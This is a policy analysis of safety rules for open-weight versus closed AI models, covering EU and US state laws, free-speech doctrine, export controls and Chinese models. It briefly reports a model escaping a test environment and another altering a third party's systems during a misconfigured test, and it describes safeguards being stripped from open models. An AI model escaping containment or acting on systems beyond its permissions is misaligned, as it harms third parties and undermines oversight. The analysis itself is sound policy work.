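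If the model's dangerous ability were in biology instead, the licence would be better. Defenders could do little in 90 days, so a tiered system that always ended in publication would only postpone the danger. The agency would need the power to stop at the closed service and keep the weights private for as long as the risk remained.

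## Should open models face the same safety rules as commercial ones?

Governments can hold the developers of open and closed models to the same safety standard, but they can't sensibly give both the same duties, because some duties require control that a developer gives up when it publishes its model's weights. The European Union and California already apply safety rules to the most powerful open models, and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. These laws differ mainly in whom they exempt.

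### Open models can be commercial too

Many open models are commercial products. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights and sells access to the model, whereas the research group EleutherAI published Pythia without selling anything. A closed model can also be non-commercial, for example if a university trains it for research and never releases it.

Publishing a model's weights limits what its developer can do after launch, and a developer that earns no money may find it harder to pay for tests and lawyers. But neither fact is a measure of how dangerous the model is. A hospital that loses its records to a hacking model suffers the same harm even if the model was free and came from a charity.

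An exemption for non-commercial work is also hard to limit to that work. The EU exempts models made purely for scientific research. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU’s AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (2024) called this a loophole, because a company could later use such a model commercially. Regulators would do better to base safety duties on what a model can do, and to consider a developer's size only when deciding how much paperwork to require.

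### Identical duties or an equal standard?

The same rule can affect developers very differently. A requirement to be able to shut down a model, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would apply to both Anthropic and Moonshot, but only Moonshot would have to stop publishing weights.

An equal standard sets a limit on danger and lets each developer choose how to stay below it. Suppose a regulator accepts at most one expected serious attack per year from any model, and a certain model would lead to ten without safeguards. A closed developer whose filters and account bans prevent 95% of them reduces the number to 0.5 and may launch the model. An open developer can't count on filters that users can switch off, so the same model fails. A weaker open model that would lead to only 0.8 attacks without any safeguards passes.

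The limit is the same for everyone, but the open developer has to keep the model itself less dangerous. Supporters of open release may find this unfair, and it is fair only if the regulator tests closed developers' safeguards just as hard. A closed model whose filters stop 80% of attacks would still lead to two successful attacks a year, so it should fail too. A regulator that assumed closed models were well guarded would favour the companies that sell them.

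### The case for testing open models too

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objects to the White House's reported decision to leave open models out of its voluntary reviews. His *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) argues that any reason for the government to supervise the safety of closed models also applies to open ones, and that whether a company publishes the weights is a separate business decision.

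The testing firm Irregular misconfigured a cybersecurity test of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which gave the model access to the internet. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after releasing the model to customers. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no sense in testing that version less rigorously just because people could download it.

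This argument is strong for accidents. A model could attack the wrong computer while trying to complete a task, no matter whose server it runs on. Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers whom MacCarthy cites, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. If anything, an open model needs more careful testing, because Meta could not correct a fault in copies that people had already downloaded.

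Opponents of equal rules reply that, for deliberate misuse, testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an open Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered, though the answer may not have been a workable recipe. MacCarthy responds that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the developer's service or by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This comparison is weak, because the developer of a closed model can refuse the fine-tuning or close the account. A better response is to test the open model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

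Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar position in July, after critics accused the company of wanting to ban open models. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he called for mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). He welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks test results should be used to judge whether open models are more dangerous, rather than anyone deciding in advance.

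Amodei added that testing would have to be global to be effective, which is the hardest part of the proposal. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so an American testing law might affect few of them. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. MacCarthy would require every model to be tested before it enters the American market, and expects this to give Washington more leverage in talks with Beijing.

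### The case against equal rules

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, accused Amodei of rejecting a ban on open models while asking Washington to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. In Techdirt (2026), he mainly attacked Amodei's call for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which helps Chinese companies build strong models cheaply. Masnick argued that if tests can find dangerous abilities regardless of their origin, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors.

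Amodei's own reason for the crackdown was to stop the Chinese government from catching up with the United States in AI. Someone can reject that reason, or doubt his motives, and still support compulsory testing. The objection that safety rules are a disguised ban is therefore weak against a rule that only requires testing.

Masnick's more modest complaint is that compulsory tests can turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the biggest companies from competition. Anthropic has never published a model's weights and would gain if its open competitors had to slow down.

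The size of this barrier depends on the threshold at which the rules apply. The computing for Meta's Llama 3.1 cost an estimated $170 million, so a $1 million safety evaluation would have added about 0.6%. The same evaluation would be unaffordable for a university group that trained a model for $100,000. A rule that covered only models well beyond what such groups can train would create a much smaller barrier than Masnick fears, although the developers it covered would still face delays and legal work.

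The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, made a similar complaint in a 2025 campaign against the original version of New York's frontier-AI law, warning of a "chilling effect" on open-source developers, start-ups and researchers. For now, though, few academic researchers seem to have much to fear from such laws. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. The models that O'Brien and colleagues built to study data filtering had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens, so each took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. The threshold in the state laws is 10^26 operations, over 4,000 times as many. The gap will shrink as computing gets cheaper, unless legislators raise the threshold.

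Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each rule should apply to whoever controls the relevant choice. He objects to treating release as the only decision that matters. The developer controls training, testing and release. A host controls which files it offers and what it tells people about their origin. The company that builds a product on the model decides what data and tools the system can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Users answer for deliberate misuse.

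Buytaert compares safety rules for AI models to those for road safety. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet government standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then injures someone. Buytaert would let a government block a model only on clear evidence that its release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open model had reached that level, but thought one eventually would.

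If responsibility follows control, an open developer should have heavier duties than a closed one before release and lighter duties afterwards. The developer fully controls the decision to publish, and Buytaert accepts that publication may be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control. A developer would therefore be abusing the principle if it gave away its weights and then disclaimed responsibility for everything that happened afterwards.

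### Which duties can an open developer meet?

Safety laws usually combine several duties, and the dispute looks different for each one.

| Duty | What an open developer can do | What hosts and deployers can do | What nobody can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the model before release, including likely alterations | Assess their own products | Foresee every later use |
| Testing | Test the model with and without safeguards, and let outsiders repeat the tests | Test the finished product | Test every altered version |
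| Documentation | Publish it with the weights | Keep it with the copies they offer | Make private users read it |
| Incident reports | Report what it learns from users, researchers and the press | Report what their own records show | Report misuse that nobody has noticed |
| Use monitoring | Monitor its own paid service | Monitor use on their own servers | Monitor private copies |
| Patching | Publish a corrected version | Install it | Force private users to install it |
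| Withdrawal | Delete its own upload and close its own service | Remove the model from their platforms | Recall every copy |
| Liability for altered versions | Answer for alterations it should have expected | Answer for their own alterations | Collect damages from someone who can't be found |

An open developer can assess, test and document a model as thoroughly as a closed developer can. Supporters of open release therefore have little reason to seek an exemption from these duties for the most powerful models. The other duties require more adjustment.

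The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, offers some reasonable substitutes for monitoring every user. Developers can collect reports from users, pay people who find faults, and search public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. They can do all of this for an open model, but these methods won't reveal a careful criminal who works alone, so they are less effective than reading a closed service's logs.

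Reporting deadlines have a similar weakness. Under the code, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns of the model's involvement, so an open developer that never finds out misses no deadline. The code partly corrects for this with instructions for developers to check police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for outsiders to report incidents.

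The duty to withdraw a model is the hardest one to replace for open developers. If a model's risks become unacceptable, the code requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary", but an open developer can only stop distributing it. The code addresses this earlier by requiring safeguards that suit the developer's release plans and can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. One example it gives is holding back the weights at first. This is close to an equal standard, because a developer that can't rely on withdrawal has to show beforehand that it won't need to withdraw the model.

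The code also stops requiring developers to protect a model's weights from theft once they publish them, since that duty would make no sense for an open model. This commitment doesn't apply at all to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

Companies that use open models take on some of the safety work. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide by an American law firm, explains that a company running a model on its own machines becomes responsible for monitoring its use, blocking inappropriate content and fixing security flaws. If the model causes harm, the company may have nobody to compensate it, whereas many paid services offer some protection. A bank can probably manage this, but a small clinic may be better off paying a host to run the open model.

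Some duties belong with these companies from the start. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, gives the example of watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-made. Because users can often remove a watermarking mechanism from an open model, De Gregorio would apply this duty to the finished application, which would cover ordinary businesses but not people who want to deceive.

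### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act gives open-source developers a small exemption and withdraws it for the most powerful models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. *Article 53*, published on the European Commission's site, exempts open-source developers from the first two duties. Open-source developers outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there.

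Providers of open models must still provide the copyright policy and the data summary because, according to Recital 104 of the EU AI Act, an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data. The exemption thus mainly covers information that people can get from an open model anyway, and is not a general exemption from safety rules.

The EU AI Act's exemption for open models ends when a model poses what the act calls systemic risk. The EU presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission can also add models trained with less computation if their capabilities match those of the most advanced ones. The developer can argue that its model lacks such capabilities. If it fails to persuade the Commission, it has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and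 secure the model against theft, whatever the licence.

For models below that level, the rules depend largely on what counts as open. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) require that everyone be free to obtain, use, change and share the model without paying. A licence fails if it permits only research, or if it requires large users to get a separate agreement. Kimi K3's licence would fail on the second ground. The MIT licence, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.3, has no such condition.

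The guidelines also exclude models whose developers make money from access itself. A developer can sell optional support or a premium version, but can't make people watch advertisements on the only website that offers the model. Under the EU's rules, a model therefore has to be both open and free of charge to qualify. A large company can still qualify if it gives the model away and earns its money elsewhere.

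The Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative in two respects. It does not require the developer to publish detailed information about training data beyond the summary. It also lets a licence forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, provided the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular groups. A developer can therefore prohibit these uses without losing its exemption, though this won't stop criminals.

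Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market and another company builds it into a product there anyway, that company takes on the duties of the model's provider. This is awkward because the company may know little about how the model was trained and have no way to find out.

Separate rules apply to finished AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the open-source exception for these systems surprisingly limited because it does not cover prohibited or high-risk uses. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education, until December 2027.

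A new EU prohibition matters more immediately for open models. It bans placing an AI system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it from making sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Providers must comply by 2 December 2026, according to Mayer Brown. Small open image models caused much of the documented harm of this kind. The prohibition depends on the type of harm, not on computing power, so it can cover systems far below the frontier. It is less clear which measures are reasonable for a model that users can alter at home.

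The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but so far it has preferred to talk to them. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, expects to use formal powers only where discussions with a company are not enough.

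The EU makes a further distinction in the Cyber Resilience Act, its security law for hardware and software. Manufacturers must fix flaws and document the security of the products they sell. Volunteers who contribute code to projects they don't control have no obligations under the act. An intermediate category covers "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators, and report certain attacks and flaws, but regulators can't fine them.

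This is a good way to protect volunteers without exempting the companies that profit from their work. It would suit a foundation that supports a program for running open models. It suits frontier models less well because their developers are mostly companies with large budgets. The act was also written for computer code, so it may not cover weights published on their own.

### What American states require

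California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The law defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deployment.

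Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. If the developer and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish a safety framework and a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. It can publish the summary at the same time as the weights.

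An open developer can meet nearly all of these duties. The revenue threshold is the weaker part of the law, as it is in the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed. It also requires a state agency to review the definitions every year, with advice from the open-source community and others.

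New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

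New York also exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, but California does not, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The exemption adds little risk while universities train only much smaller models. If a university ever trained a frontier model and published the weights, the public would have as much reason to want a risk assessment as it would for a company's model. Public funding for the tests would be a better way to help universities than an exemption.

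Illinois has gone furthest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the state's SB 315 is similar to the other two laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, however, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. An auditor can examine an open developer's tests and records as easily as a closed developer's, but an annual audit could come too late for an open model because the developer may have published the weights months earlier.

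### Who answers for an altered copy?

California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Open-source developers objected that they could not shut down other people's copies, and legislators limited the duty to copies under the developer's control.

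Altered copies were harder to deal with. The final bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor altered versions would cause critical harm, such as mass casualties. Somebody who fine-tuned a model would have taken over responsibility only after spending more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. Most alterations cost far less, so the original developer would have remained responsible for them.

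De Gregorio objects that such a duty is disproportionate for open developers, who can't see or control what others do with their models, and that it quietly favours closed ones. The objection is right about alterations that nobody could have expected. But a developer knows that people will remove its model's refusals, and it can test the altered model before publication. Reasonable care could have meant running that test and acting on the results. Newsom objected mainly that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

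The EU moves responsibility to the person who alters a model only if the change is significant. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a change is significant if it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This protects ordinary users well, since a hospital that adapts a model to its own notes would use far less than that.

The same rule of thumb misses some of the most dangerous alterations. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous biological knowledge to their filtered models, the fine-tuning used less than a thousandth of the computing used for the original training, far below the limit of a third. The Commission could still decide that such a change significantly increased the risk, because the computing limit is only an indication. It would be sensible to state this in the guidelines and add an explicit rule for anyone who knowingly restores a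 dangerous ability and publishes the result.

California's SB 53 does not treat people who fine-tune a model as frontier developers unless they have used more than 10^26 operations themselves. In New York, Governor Hochul's memo on signing the first version of the RAISE Act did at least say that a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting an incident with a model altered by an unrelated party (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

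A fair rule would hold the original developer responsible for cheap, predictable alterations, since the developer can test for them before release. It would also hold responsible anyone who deliberately makes a model more dangerous and shares it. This rule would be fairly easy to enforce against a company with an office and a bank account, but much harder to enforce against someone who uploads an altered model under a false name, or against a foreign developer that ignores the law.

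## Could limits on publication survive in court and be enforced?

In the United States, a law requiring companies to get a license before publishing certain model weights would probably survive a court challenge if it set clear standards and gave applicants quick access to a court, although it is unclear whether weights count as speech. The law could stop American companies from publishing a model and American hosts from distributing it, but it could not recall copies already downloaded or control a developer in China.

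### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and in the 1990s programmers used it to fight export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, needed the State Department's permission to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The department refused to let him publish either the source code or a paper describing the method. Bernstein sued and won. The appeals court reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also ruled that the First Amendment protects encryption source code.

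People often sum up these cases as "code is speech", and some supporters of open release argue that weights deserve the same protection. The law professor Rozenshtein (2024) disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. The Bernstein opinion has no legal force, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government settled before a new ruling. The opinion also covered only source code, which people write and read, and not object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Weights are more like object code, since even a skilled engineer can't simply read them.

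Publishing weights tells people something about the model, but Rozenshtein cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that this isn't enough to make them speech. Handing somebody a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. A better objection is that the law may protect the publication of scientific data even when the data is as unreadable as weights. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something. That is true of Kimi K3, but less so of a model like Pythia, which a research group published largely so that others could study it.

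Other lawyers base their arguments on what a model produces. An article in Lawfare calls language models a form of "pure speech", which would subject limits on them to strict scrutiny. Under that test, the government must show a compelling reason for a rule and use the least restrictive means. Salib (2024) replies that a chatbot's answer expresses the views of neither its developer nor its user, so nobody protected by the First Amendment is speaking. Salib still expects courts to apply a milder test to rules on tools that help people speak. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also takes a middle position, accepting that free-speech law could limit some rules on weights.

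Users may have rights too. Rozenshtein notes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game just because the game consists of object code, and a ban on weights might similarly interfere with a right to use the model. He answers that most people use models online and don't need the weights. But online access doesn't help a hospital that can't send its records to another company, and his answer fails altogether if the government also bans online access.

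Even if weights are speech, a court could uphold limits on publishing them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. The same reasoning could support a limit on a model that can break into computers. It would be harder to apply to a model that explains how to grow a virus, since the danger lies partly in the words the model produces. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, argues that most current proposals for AI rules restrict content and would fail strict scrutiny. But his examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, and preventing mass killing is a much stronger reason for a restriction than the reasons behind those bans.

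### A licence with speech protections

A licensing system makes the free-speech problem harder because it stops publication in advance. Lawyers call this prior restraint, and American courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment after publication. But punishing someone for releasing open weights can't undo the release.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes that legislators build speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. This is sensible because the protections would let the law survive in court if weights are ruled to be speech, and in either case would limit officials' power to favour or punish particular companies.

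The Supreme Court set out the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that the board must decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, the board had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. The Supreme Court later relaxed some of these requirements for permits that don't depend on what a person wants to say, but it still required clear standards that a judge can check.

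Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that approval rules for releasing models would probably be lawful under this kind of procedure, even if weights are speech. But they think courts would presume a ban on publishing AI research unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A legislature therefore has a much better chance of restricting the release of weights than the publication of papers that explain how to make them.

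By these standards, the two best-known American drafts have opposite weaknesses. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a release for up to 45 days before the developer could challenge the order in court. If weights are speech, that provision is an obvious target for a lawsuit. Anthropic's leaked draft would require the department to seek the order from a court, as *Freedman* requires, but would let the developer publish while the judge was still deciding. A better law would impose a short wait and require the government to go to court before it ends.

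In 1979, the government persuaded a judge to temporarily block the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. About six months later, a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. A developer could likewise argue that blocking its model's release protects nobody if a foreign model at least as dangerous is already online. A judge, like a regulator, might therefore consider the release's marginal risk and the government's ability to enforce a limit.

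Officials also need authority from Congress. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Mark and Scher discuss one obstacle, the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. They expect that a system for approving models would need a new law. Requiring a law also makes democratic sense, because elected representatives would have to vote on the limit.

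### Why export controls leave out published models

Export-control law generally excludes published material. The Biden administration's export rule followed this tradition by exempting open models. According to Gomes, the exemption covered any weights available to the public with no restrictions on sharing them further. A company that had trained a very powerful closed model could therefore have needed a licence to send the weights to one foreign customer, but not to post them publicly.

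The exclusion has reasonable origins, even though it seems to defeat the aim of keeping dangerous abilities from spreading. Requiring a licence for something that anybody can already download protects nobody, and the encryption cases made officials wary of controlling publication. Neither reason rules out controlling the first upload of a new model. The Commerce Department has set a precedent by keeping control, since 2020, of certain files for making guns on 3D printers, even when somebody posts them online. It could try to write a similar exception for the weights of models above a certain level of danger, although developers would probably challenge its authority to do so.

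The order against Anthropic shows how awkward these controls are for AI. On 12 June the department told the company by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreigners inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Harvard Law Review points out that the law is unsettled on whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Publishing weights sends a copy of the model abroad, which fits the ordinary meaning of an export much better, but the rules exclude published weights.

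Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but "only at the right chokepoints". Few chokepoints remain after publication, so the most promising ones are the chips used for training and the moment before upload.

### From training to private copies

| Point of control | Whom a law can bind | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chip makers and cloud companies | Some very large training runs, or at least their timing | Training on chips beyond its reach |
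| Upload | The developer | Open release by a company with an office and money in the country | Release by foreign developers, thieves or leakers |
| Hosting | Platforms such as Hugging Face | Easy downloads | Copies on foreign platforms and file-sharing networks |
| Cloud use | Companies that rent out chips | Use of the largest models by customers the company checks | Use of small models at home, or of large ones on foreign servers |
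| Private copies | Whoever holds the copy | Use by businesses that fear a fine | Secret use |

Controls on training have the widest reach, because a model must be trained before anyone can publish it. In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued that the United States and its allies still control the key chokepoints, since China can't make enough advanced AI chips. But Chinese companies can rent chips they can't buy. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips.

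In May, Carnegie described these rentals as legal under American law. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, published in July, says export controls have expanded to cover remote cloud services. Whatever the exact rules are, American policy has been inconsistent. In January 2026 the government reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China while members of Congress were seeking to restrict remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

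People also disagree about what chip controls have achieved. An article in Lawfare calls them "a cautionary tale", because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. But the gap might have narrowed faster without them, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers in July because it lacked computing capacity. A more cautious article in Just Security says the controls may gain time but can't determine who leads in AI. The controls may even encourage open release, since the shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies publish their weights. They also restrict a company's harmless models as much as its dangerous ones.

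The upload is the best point of control for domestic developers. A company like Amazon or Meta would lose too much by openly breaking a publication law. The law would also have to require good security, because a thief could publish stolen weights.

Hosts can delete a banned model and refuse new copies. Recognising those copies takes some effort, because even a tiny change to a file gives it a different digital fingerprint. Comparing the weights instead would catch most fine-tuned versions, but hosts would have to check a vast number of uploads. They also can't remove copies from foreign platforms such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

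Cloud companies matter most for models like Kimi K3, which few people can run on their own equipment. The government could require these companies to identify customers who rent enough chips to run such a model and to refuse those who want to run a banned one. But cloud companies don't normally inspect what their customers run, and many customers would object if they did. A smaller model may need only one good computer, so this control gets weaker as developers fit more ability into fewer weights.

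Private copies are almost impossible to control. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive and would take about 35 hours to download over a household connection of 100 megabits per second. The police might find a copy while investigating another crime, but they couldn't search for every copy without monitoring everyone's computers, which would be a far greater intrusion than a limit on publication.

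### Would only lawful users obey?

The AI reporter Tony Peng argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights. MacCarthy, who wants to ban models that fail safety tests, compares this argument to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban many acts that criminals still commit, including copyright infringement and sharing images of child abuse. A ban that reached Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would drive a dangerous model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary users.

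MacCarthy is right that a ban doesn't need to be perfect to be useful, because casual misusers often give up when something becomes inconvenient. But the comparison with guns is weak, because a smuggler has to obtain and move each gun, while one person who keeps a copy of a model can supply everyone else for almost nothing. Child abuse images are a closer comparison, and the ban on them works partly because nearly every country has one and the images have no lawful use that people would miss.

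An open model has many lawful uses, so the value of a ban depends on who obeys it. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model and 10,000 security teams would use it for defence. If a ban on hosting deters 600 of the misusers and nearly all the security teams, it prevents a lot of misuse, as MacCarthy argues, but mostly burdens lawful users, as Peng argues. Whether it makes people safer depends on how much harm the remaining 400 can do against weaker defences. A government could weaken defences less by letting approved security teams keep using the model, though this would exclude small organisations that never get approval.

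A ban also works much better before publication than afterwards, because there is nothing for the 400 to find if the developer never uploads the weights. MacCarthy accepts that the main difficulty is with developers, servers and customers outside American jurisdiction.

### Chinese models

In July 2026, after Moonshot presented Kimi K3, American officials began to talk about restricting Chinese models. Lawfare reported that the administration was considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List and issuing an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". According to MacCarthy, these ideas were meant to retaliate against Chinese companies for allegedly training their models on the answers of American ones.

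The measures would have different effects. The Entity List restricts what companies may supply to a listed firm, so listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to get chips but would not stop an American from downloading K3. Liability for hosts would remove the model from American platforms and clouds. Sanctions could forbid dealings with Moonshot, but people could still download the free weights from somebody else.

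Sanctions might also fail in court. Since 1988, Congress has excluded "informational materials" from the president's emergency power to restrict trade, and in 2020 judges relied on that exclusion when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban the Chinese video app TikTok. The exclusion does not limit laws passed by Congress, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that penalised app stores and hosting companies for carrying TikTok while it stayed under Chinese control.

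The TikTok ruling gives opponents of Chinese models limited help, because the Court upheld the law mainly on the grounds that the app collected data on millions of Americans that the Chinese government could obtain. A model that runs on a hospital's own computers need not send anything to China. As a company in China, Moonshot has no free-speech rights under American law, but Americans have some right to receive foreign speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If weights are speech, American users could bring a similar case.

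A narrower proposal followed on 20 November in a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs recommended barring Chinese open models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

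These would be limits on use, which are much easier to defend in court and enforce than limits on publication, because the government may choose its own suppliers and can check a contractor or a power company. They make sense if the worry is that a Chinese model contains a hidden fault or that an important system depends on a foreign supplier. They would not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3 and using it to attack a power company, and they could make the attack easier if the company's defenders had been using the same model and have nothing as good to replace it.

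A wider ban would force many American firms to rebuild products and pay more for replacement models. Chinese open models accounted for roughly 61% of usage among the top models on the marketplace OpenRouter in 2026, according to Lawfare. A ban would also affect users elsewhere, because Hugging Face is an American company that serves the whole world. A clinic in Kenya, for example, could lose its usual source of a model and would probably turn to a Chinese platform. China is already courting such users. In July, 29 countries became founding members of its World AI Cooperation Organization, which Cheung and Wang describe as an attempt to close the "intelligence gap" for developing countries.

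### What an agreement with China would have to cover

Because the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, an agreement between them would cover most developers that could train a frontier model. MacCarthy thinks they could cooperate on the risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control if the shared interest is narrow and technical. The two countries already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres.

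The two governments would first have to agree which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish, and how to test for them with safeguards removed. Developers in both countries would have to wait for the test results before uploading weights. Hosting sites in both countries would have to remove models that failed, or a model banned from Hugging Face would stay on ModelScope. The agreement would also need rules for stolen weights and for developers that move to a third country.

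Limits on publication would be unusually easy to verify because, unlike a training run, publishing a model to the whole world can't be done secretly. The other side could download the weights and test them within days. It would be much harder to check before publication that each government's testers were honest, which is a good reason to let both countries' testers examine the same models. This has some precedent, since the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights became public.

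Existing export-control agreements are a poor substitute. SIPRI's *Regulating Transfers of AI Algorithms, Training Data and Models* finds that it is open to interpretation how far multilateral standards apply to AI models. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main agreement on sensitive civilian technology, does not cover software in the public domain, and China is not a member.

Fairness may be the hardest part, because a limit on open release alone would hurt Chinese companies much more than OpenAI or Anthropic. The Chinese companies depend on free weights to win users abroad. Beijing would have little reason to accept the limit unless Washington also restricted dangerous closed models or offered something else. MacCarthy proposes requiring safety tests for access to the American market. That would be a weak threat to a developer that only gives its model away, but a stronger one to a developer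 like Moonshot that also sells access to its models.

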